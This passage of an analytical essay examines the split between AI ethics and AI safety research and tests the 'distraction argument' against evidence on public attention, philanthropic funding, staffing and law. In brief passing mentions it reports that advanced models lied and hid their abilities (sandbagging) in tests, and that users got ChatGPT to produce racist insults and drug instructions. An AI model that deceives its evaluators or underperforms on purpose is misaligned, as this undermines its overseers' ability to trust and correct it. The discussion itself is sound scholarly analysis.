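Keywords are also a crude way to sort papers. The safety list includes "explainability", which ethics researchers study too. In a check on hand-labelled papers, the safety list wrongly matched 41 per cent of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list wrongly matched 56 per cent. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, but still assigned papers to camps by keyword. The study is reasonable evidence that the camps mostly work separately, but it doesn't show exactly how separate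 they are.

Researchers can also learn from each other's work without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The two literatures had grown more similar over time, with safety papers moving towards ethics more than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have made all recent papers sound more alike.

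Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety research share many subjects, including how to learn what people value, how to explain a model's decisions and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. But ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, and safety researchers almost never did. This is the clearest evidence that one form of collaboration the sociotechnical view asks for is rare. The comparison left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", partly because it is unclear what the term means in practice. The Curtis agenda partly supports that complaint, since it puts liability law and the inner workings of neural networks under the same heading.

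### How AI safety recruits and judges evidence

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe AI safety as a coherent "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They connect it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They argue that the community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research, and prize competitions.

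Recruitment and belief can reinforce each other in the AI safety community. In one imagined example, a computer science student joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the community's forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks discussed there. Ahmed added at Stanford that forecasts also attract researchers, especially when AI advances faster than predicted.

Valenzuela and Harding report Ahmed's observation that the AI safety community uses the AI Alignment Forum, a website where moderators decide who is expert enough to contribute, as a substitute for a journal. Ahmed also found that safety researchers did not agree on how to measure progress, but thought that ethics researchers could learn from how well the safety community organises itself.

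Some safety researchers defend these habits as necessary. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says it is much easier to hire people he already knows. Conventional peer review also has faults, including overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish quickly, but not to avoid outside criticism afterwards.

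Others inside the field are more critical. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in academic venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, while others said they were too busy or did not know how to write academic papers. Those who gave the first answer were assuming that outsiders had little to teach them, which they could not know without asking.

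The AI safety community is also not fully united. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. However, there was more opposition to such views than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is, but they do show that people who share forums and funders can disagree about fundamental questions.

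They may still share a weakness in how they judge evidence. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with research from about 50 years ago on language in apes, when scientists read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of researchers, most of whom expect very powerful AI soon, may over-interpret odd behaviour in models in the same way. It takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for stronger evidence. Historians of science could help because they know how researchers in earlier fields came to mistake their hopes or fears for results.

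### Obstacles to joint work

The camps publish in different places. Safety researchers often use forums and preprints, which appear without peer review. Ahmed and colleagues published their study in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors argued that the AI industry's wealth and power limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Both groups have reasons for their choice, but publishing separately makes it easier for each to overlook the other's work.

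AI safety researchers and social scientists depend on different sources of money. Donors connected to effective altruism dominate the funding of non-profit AI safety research. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving also funds. A sociologist with no contacts in this network may find it hard to join a safety project, and a safety researcher who depends on the network for funding has little reason to spend months learning sociology.

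Shared conferences help only if people engage with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for events where each group presents its own work and avoids disagreements. The first AIES conference brought both fields together, but little exchange followed. Roytburg and Miller propose workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. That would produce more joint papers, though some authors might add a colleague's name without using that colleague's knowledge.

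Different standards of evidence are harder to overcome. A safety researcher may treat a model's behaviour in an artificial test as a warning about more capable models, whereas an ethics researcher may want to know whom the model has harmed. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Such benchmarks could work for harms that testers can score, but they would not detect changes outside the model, such as a hospital closing its telephone line.

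Converting a social concept into a score can also remove what made it useful. Participants at Stanford gave the example of intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism can combine to produce distinct harms. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, using a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so when it later dismissed its newest workers first, Black women were especially vulnerable. A formula that compared job losses by race and sex together could detect the difference. But it would not show that an apparently neutral rule had carried past discrimination into the present, and someone would need to know that to choose a remedy.

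Engineers have the opposite complaint, that social critics' recommendations are too general to implement. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument": a demand for justice or inclusion does not tell an engineer what to change in a model. The complaint is fair when the critic wants a different model. STELA addressed it by turning focus-group discussions into rules for a chatbot. But many recommendations are meant for people who can act on them without writing code. A legislator can change the burden of proof, and a hospital manager can guarantee two hours a day for the telephone line.

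## The distraction argument, premise by premise

The distraction argument is the complaint that talk of extinction diverts attention and resources from present harms. Along with separate journals, donors and standards of evidence, it helps keep the two camps apart. Critics renewed the argument in the autumn of 2026, after employees of leading AI companies publicly warned that AI might kill everyone.

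### What critics said in 2026

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused company leaders of marketing unreliable systems as "superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A month later she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She linked the warnings to OpenAI and Anthropic's planned share sales and to the defence contracts they wanted.

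Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill everyone would need a way to do it, and that nobody had convincingly explained how it would. He added that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made AI companies richer and more powerful.

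Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts that people should worry about an apocalypse. But he complained to Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that a public panicking about extinction will not be able to discuss anything else. He wanted governments to work out how to encourage companies to assist workers instead of replacing them.

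AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, also takes long-term risks seriously. But in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that speculation about superintelligence gets too much attention and money while powerful systems already need governing. They would rather assess how AI affects people's rights and investigate the spread of data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) also points to data centres, as well as AI in war. Emily Bender, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told the BBC that fear diverts attention from environmental damage and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

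These critics rely on different claims. Gebru and Marcus think extinction is implausible, and they agree with AlgorithmWatch that AI companies gain from talk about it. Mollick and AlgorithmWatch stress that attention is finite. If extinction is implausible, money spent on preventing it is wasted even if it would not otherwise have gone toward present harms. If companies gain from talk of extinction, legislators should be wary of executives' advice even if the danger is real. Only the claim about finite attention is strictly about distraction, and Mollick can make it while taking extinction seriously.

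### A speaker's motive and the truth of a warning

Evidence that AI companies profit from talk of extinction is a reason to check their claims, but it does not show that the claims are false. A locksmith who warns of burglars will sell more locks if people believe the warning, whether or not it is true.

Marcus treats these questions separately. He thinks the warnings have enriched the companies, but that many insiders believe them. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Sincere people can be wrong, and Marcus doubts that experts on neural networks know much about how wars work.

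Gebru's claim that the companies issue warnings out of self-interest is hard to test. She said the companies had stepped up their warnings as the share sales approached and were now using them as an excuse not to sell shares. If the warnings serve the companies' interests whether or not they sell, neither choice could count against her claim.

Loi and colleagues argue more specifically that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss because it never threatens profits, since either people keep control of AI and the companies go on earning, or people lose control and profits no longer matter. But measures against extinction can cost companies a great deal, as the pause letter's proposed halt to training would have. The companies therefore have an interest in talk of extinction that leads to no such measures, and legislators can guard against this by writing the rules themselves.

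Critics have interests too. Gebru and Mollick both had new books when they gave their interviews, but that doesn't affect whether they were right.

### The argument as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it

The distraction argument had spread mainly through interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, with little academic scrutiny. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put it into a form that people could check:

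1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would reduce work on present harms.

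| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it reduce work on present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since investment can support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and politicians | Probably not, because they already had money and power | It could, but companies in many industries lobby for self-regulation |
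| Companies talk about the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they played down current harms |
| Laws for future systems | Mostly not: California passed laws on deepfakes | No: California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle, if rules applied only to future abilities |

They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accepted that some distraction is possible. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. The other six list only universities, a business school and a military academy as affiliations. Uuk's job and the companies' profits are both reasons to examine the evidence closely, and that evidence is uneven.

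ChatGPT explains the jump in investment after 2022 well. But Marcus's claim covers a whole decade, including the years before ChatGPT when investors were deciding whether to back companies like OpenAI, so figures from 2022 onwards cannot test it. He offers little evidence of his own. He says venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone warns of extinction, but investment was rising anyway, so he would need to compare the periods after warnings with other periods.

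If the warnings did attract investors, the result could be worse than distraction, because the extra capital would pay for more data centres and more systems that replace workers. That would increase present harms even if nobody working on those harms lost a grant. Swoboda and colleagues miss this possibility because they ask only whether investment takes resources away from work on current harms.

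On executives, Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies influenced policy while playing down the dangers of their products. This shows that an industry can gain influence without raising an alarm, but not that an alarm would be useless to it. A warning that cigarettes kill doesn't make them more attractive to buyers, whereas a warning that AI could overthrow humanity implies that it is very capable, and capability is what AI companies sell. The alarm has also reached politicians. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind such warnings, records that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the extinction statement of May 2023.

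There is even less evidence about what companies choose to discuss. Google's chief executive called his company's biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable", and OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements stopped staff from alerting regulators to risks. But a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to discuss the distant future with legislators. Swoboda and colleagues reply more persuasively that frightening legislators is a dangerous way to avoid regulation, though the danger depends on the regulation. A law that requires tests of future models would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a current model, so a company might welcome it as a substitute for liability.

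Politicians can deal with present harms while people around them discuss extinction. California's legislative choices show this, as does an executive order from President Biden, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. But these are two American examples from before 2025, and they don't show how many laws on present harms would have passed without the discussion of extinction.

The argument is also easy to underrate because its first premise lists four effects together. The premise is false if any one of them is missing, but a critic needs only one real effect that reduces work on present harms.

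### A version that needs only a fixed budget

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote soon after the extinction statement, argues that concern about extinction draws attention and resources away from problems such as bias, whatever companies' motives are. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time and funders have limited money. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention. A grant, a committee seat or an hour devoted to extinction risk cannot also go to bias, even if the danger of extinction is real.

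This example budget shows when the argument works. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on the risks of AI, with $20 million for preventing extinction and $80 million for present harms. After a series of warnings, it raises spending on preventing extinction to $50 million. The table shows the results, in millions of dollars, if the total stays at $100 million or grows to $120 million, and if none or half of the work on preventing extinction also helps with present harms.

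| Situation | Share of extinction work that helps with both | Extinction | Present harms | All spending that helps with present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | None | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Fixed total | None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Larger total | None | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Before the warnings | Half | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| Fixed total | Half | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Larger total | Half | 50 | 70 | 95 |

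In this example, neither the larger total nor the overlap is enough alone to prevent a loss, but together they produce a gain. If $\Delta T$ is the increase in the total, $\Delta E$ the increase in spending on extinction and $q$ the share of that spending that helps with both problems, the change in what helps with present harms is

$$\Delta P = \Delta T - (1-q)\,\Delta E$$

Work on present harms therefore loses funding unless new money covers the part of the increase that helps only with extinction risk. That part is the full $30 million if none of the increase also helps with present harms, and $15 million if half of it does.

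Häggström (2024), a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, makes the same point without the arithmetic in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that attention to one field can either take from a fixed total, leaving less for the other, or raise interest in AI's effects generally, some of which reaches the other field. He concludes that only evidence can show which happens.

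Whether a budget is fixed depends on the resource. A parliamentary committee has limited time, so an hour of testimony about superintelligence leaves one hour less for other topics. People's capacity for worry seems less fixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which warnings about extinction did not reduce concern about current harms, but notes that this leaves open whether such warnings affect funding and regulation. The effect of a donation depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. If someone who gives $10 million to prevent an AI takeover would otherwise have given it to asteroid research, work on bias has lost no funding.

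The overlap also varies. Richards and colleagues accept that research on detecting manipulation by AI would help now as well as later. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, argued more generally in December 2022 that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by AI had the same problem, because companies did not know how to control their systems. At the time, users were getting ChatGPT to produce racist insults and instructions for making drugs. A political remedy can also address both present and future harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* questions why private companies have so much power over the future, whether or not extinction is likely.

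But some measures against extinction could make present harms worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the open release of models and training data. This might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. That would make $q$ negative in the formula. If every dollar spent on preventing extinction undid 20 cents' worth of work on present harms, the government would need $36 million of new money to prevent a loss, which is more than the whole increase.

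### Could present harms crowd out preparation for catastrophe?

If a budget is fixed, work on present harms also leaves less for preventing catastrophes. Suppose a parliament has time for one AI law a year. It bans sexual deepfakes after a scandal, then regulates hiring software after a lawsuit, then labels political advertisements before an election. Each law is a reasonable response to a harm whose victims can testify. But the parliament never gets to a law that would make it harder to order the materials for an engineered virus, because that catastrophe would have no victims until it was too late to prevent it.

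Richards and colleagues write that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". With a fixed budget, this can be right only if work on present harms does much more to prevent a catastrophe than work on catastrophe does to reduce present harms. One of their examples is teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI, which would also make it harder for a future system to manipulate them. But other work on present harms, such as securing better royalties for musicians, would do very little to prevent an engineered epidemic.

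Häggström expected AI safety and AI ethics researchers to accuse each other of taking all the attention, but found that such accusations came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers hardly ever objected to the work of AI ethicists, and were annoyed mainly when ethicists told them to stop talking about extinction. The closest counterpart he found was a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias was happening now and needed urgent attention.

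This silence is weak evidence that no crowding out occurs in that direction. Much of AI safety has its own donors, so its researchers may seldom compete with ethicists for grants, though both compete for time in parliament. The reverse argument needs the same proof as the original, because the parliament in the example might have ignored engineered viruses even if nobody had made a deepfake.

### When diversion would be justified

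Some people would accept that attention to extinction takes resources from present harms and say that it should. They reason that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, whereas a society can correct a biased algorithm and at least partly compensate its victims. Swoboda and colleagues mention the related point that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence.

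There can be a case for this view even if we count only people alive today. Suppose a government could certainly save 10,000 lives by spending a sum of money on present harms. With about eight billion people alive, spending the same sum on preventing extinction would save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800,000.

Nobody can measure such a change. Loi and colleagues call this false precision. A gambler can learn the odds of a coin by tossing it many times, but estimates of extinction from AI are personal judgments about something that has never happened. Even a risk as large as Hubinger's 10 per cent would not show that a particular programme reduces it. Marcus says none of the safety work "Doomers" have funded has produced a working solution to the core problem. If so, the benefit of funding more of it may be small, though research on a hard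 problem can be worthwhile long before it succeeds.

Richards and colleagues compare the argument with Pascal's wager, the claim that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. By that reasoning, even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite concern, but they point out that people do not set priorities this way. Societies spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because a strike is unlikely. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on infinite stakes and a minute probability, but it does not answer Hubinger, who thinks the probability is high. Häggström still accepts the argument from distant generations but has become less keen to use it in public debate. He thinks it is more direct to stress that AI might, within years, kill people who are alive today.

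The dispute therefore depends on whether the danger is real. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes, doubts about the arguments for an AI takeover make other causes relatively more attractive. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that people should become more sceptical that a catastrophe will happen soon, because 60 years have passed without self-improving or strategically misaligned machines, while lost jobs and concentrated power are already visible. But the absence of such machines counts against the theory only if the theory predicted them by now, and nobody expected the programs of 1985 to be strategically misaligned. More recently, researchers have documented advanced models lying and hiding their abilities in tests, which is at least a primitive form of the misalignment the paper says is missing.

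Other objections would apply even if the danger were real. Loi and colleagues argue that expected-value calculations leave no room for rights. On their view, if a faulty risk score keeps someone in jail, a small reduction in a distant risk cannot override that person's claim to release. They also argue that rights violations can weaken democracies until those democracies can no longer cooperate against existential threats, which is a version of the case for accumulative risk. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects on grounds of fairness. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she worries that a risk will count as big enough only once it threatens the most privileged people.

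Whittaker's objection is stronger against the people who set priorities than against the priority itself, since extinction would kill low-wage workers too. The objection about rights means that a government may not leave people in jail unjustly to save money for alignment research, but the government still has to divide whatever money is left after it has respected their rights.

Giving priority to preventing extinction would still leave some money for present harms. Suppose a funder thinks that preventing extinction matters nine times as much as reducing present harms, and that extra money does less and less good in each area, as extra nursing hours did in the hospital. If we model the benefits with the same logarithms, the best division of $100 million is $90 million for preventing extinction and $10 million for reducing present harms, because the first few million in a neglected area do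 so much good. Present harms would get nothing only if the weight on extinction were infinite, as in Pascal's wager.

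## Evidence on crowding out: attention, money, staff and law

Whether warnings of extinction crowd out work on present harms depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose Foundations A and B each gave $10 million to work on AI bias in 2022. Foundation A then began to fund research on extinction too, and by 2025 its grants for work on bias had grown to $12 million. Foundation B never funded such research, and its grants for work on bias grew to $15 million. Foundation A gave more to work on bias than before, but the comparison suggests that it would have given another $3 million if it had not funded research on extinction. Conversely, a cut in grants is not necessarily evidence of crowding out, since a foundation may give less because its investments have fallen.

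Researchers have run a controlled comparison for public attention. For money, staff and law, the evidence consists mostly of totals, dates and stated reasons.

### Public attention

If extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms, people who have just read one should worry less about those harms than people who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

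Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, had participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed some of these ratings.

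| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
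| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all were false, about three would still appear true by chance at the usual significance threshold.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which shows that participants had absorbed them. Yet five of the six results for immediate harms were increases. The exception, the May result for impact, did not recur in June. But the June experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a small effect in Britain. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

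This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which one fear drives out another. But the experiments measured only immediate reactions to a brief exposure, while the public has had years of such warnings. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about everything at once. The experiments therefore don't test what happens with budgets or legislation, where people have to choose which harms to prioritize.

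Arvind Narayanan, who had shared the concern about distraction, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither the effect on individuals' opinions nor the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments had turned out as critics feared. He also thought that the ethics and safety camps, though reluctant to work together, had often benefited from each other's lobbying since President Biden's executive order of 2023.

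#### Messages, searches and polls

Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to displace other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

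Forced choices show only how messages compare, so the extinction messages could have been persuasive and still come last. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average. The test also did not measure whether reading about extinction makes people care less about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because they expect public pressure on those subjects to produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners follow this advice, present harms will get more attention, though partly from people whose aim is to reduce catastrophic risk.

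Search data are consistent with the message test. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" all rose in 2023 after the risk of extinction from AI became news. That rise is hard to interpret because ChatGPT was drawing people to every AI topic at the time. After adjusting for general interest in AI, periods with more searches about extinction had somewhat fewer about copyright, very slightly fewer about AI ethics, and no fewer about algorithmic bias.

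Polls show that people worry about several things at once. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which about 60 per cent feared losing control of AI. In a national Future of Life Institute poll, described in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

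A single poll cannot show whether one worry has displaced another. To find out, pollsters would have to ask similar people the same questions for years and make them rank the harms, as voters and politicians must.

### Philanthropic money

Donors who want to prevent catastrophe are giving much more than they used to. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the amounts that 13 funders gave or expect to give add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

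The largest comparable effort on present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. It plans to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. This averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of the 2026 total for AI safety. The coalition's shared fund has started slowly. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $8 million for 12 organisations and another $10 million for an open call, though members also make their own grants. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million for similar work, according to European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

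The true gap is probably smaller, because nobody seems to have listed the donors who fund work on present harms as thoroughly as Manifund has listed safety donors. Some safety money also goes to work on present harms. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's effects on young people in its programme.

If funders had not feared extinction from AI, most of their safety money would probably not have gone to AI's present harms. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund global health and farm animal welfare through it, and those budgets are growing too. Without the concern about extinction, they would most likely have given the money to malaria charities and hen welfare. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders had been in the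 field for a long time, and that few new funders had brought much money.

Foundations that support work on present harms have not obviously cut their funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also raised its annual support for Gebru's institute from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, and Humanity AI's later pledge was much larger. But Foundation A's grants also grew, so growth alone cannot rule out crowding out.

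The best evidence would come from donors who fund both kinds of work. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also funded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The 2026 grant came from a programme called "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", which might otherwise have spent the money on present harms. Together, the two grants are less than a thousandth of Humanity AI's pledge. Comparing many such foundations with similar ones that fund no safety work, before and after 2023, would turn the example of Foundations A and B into a real test.

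Safety work could crowd out other causes among new donors. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of philanthropic money, and people who have just become rich may not have settled on a cause. If safety organisations persuade a donor who was about to support work on discrimination to fund them instead, that is crowding out even though no existing grant has shrunk.

Spending by governments and companies is much harder to judge, because no comparable totals are available for the two kinds of work. Companies rarely separate alignment research from product development, and a team that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide could appear in a budget as safety, ethics or customer support. An outside auditor would need several years of data on spending by task to tell whether one kind of work had grown at the other's expense.

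### Staff

In 2023 Lazar and Nelson pointed to companies that were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting their trust and safety teams. That pattern fits the distraction argument, but the timing fits it less well. Twitter dismissed its team for ethical machine learning in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company and laid off about half of its employees. Microsoft's cut to its ethics and society team, part of 10,000 job losses, became public in March 2023, just before the pause letter. Concern about extinction already existed, but it was not yet as prominent as it was when critics began to blame it for distraction.

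Later cuts also affected alignment staff. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and said that safety had come second to "shiny products". If companies treat both kinds of staff as a cost, new products displace both groups, rather than one group displacing the other.

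These are a few well-known cases, not a systematic count. We lack records of headcount by function at each large company and of where staff went. If ethics staff moved to alignment teams, or if managers closed ethics posts to fill alignment posts, that would be strong evidence of crowding out. If both teams shrank whenever a company laid people off, crowding out would be the wrong explanation.

Organisations that work on present harms may also find it harder to recruit, even if they lose no funding. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries so that they can compete for talent, and it reports more promising projects than people to work on them. A young computer scientist who could study either hiring software or deceptive models may well choose the better-paid job. Surveys asking new graduates which other jobs they considered could measure this effect.

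The clearest public record on staff and skills is from the American government, where both fields came under pressure at the same time. In February 2025 the Trump administration planned mass dismissals of recently hired federal employees. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reports that the dismissals would include most of the staff of the new US AI Safety Institute. A week earlier in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

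In March the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed its terms for outside researchers who worked with the institute. According to *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" instead. If safety had been displacing fairness, NIST would have kept safety and dropped fairness. It dropped both, which suggests a different danger, that politicians who dislike work on bias will come to distrust anything called safety.

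### Britain's AI Security Institute

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation. Whether the summit's emphasis on catastrophe left present harms neglected depends on what those processes did.

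The same question arises about the renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, when the institute's remit stopped including bias. *Letter AI Security Institute* shows that concern about loss of control influenced the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. Kyle cited the warning in the first *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. No other change to a government body comes as close to what the distraction argument predicts.

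Security and growth were at least as prominent among the reasons. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. It also gave the institute a team to work on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Such misuse is a present harm, so the institute replaced work on some present harms with work on others. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security. American politics may have mattered too, since the announcement came days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration.

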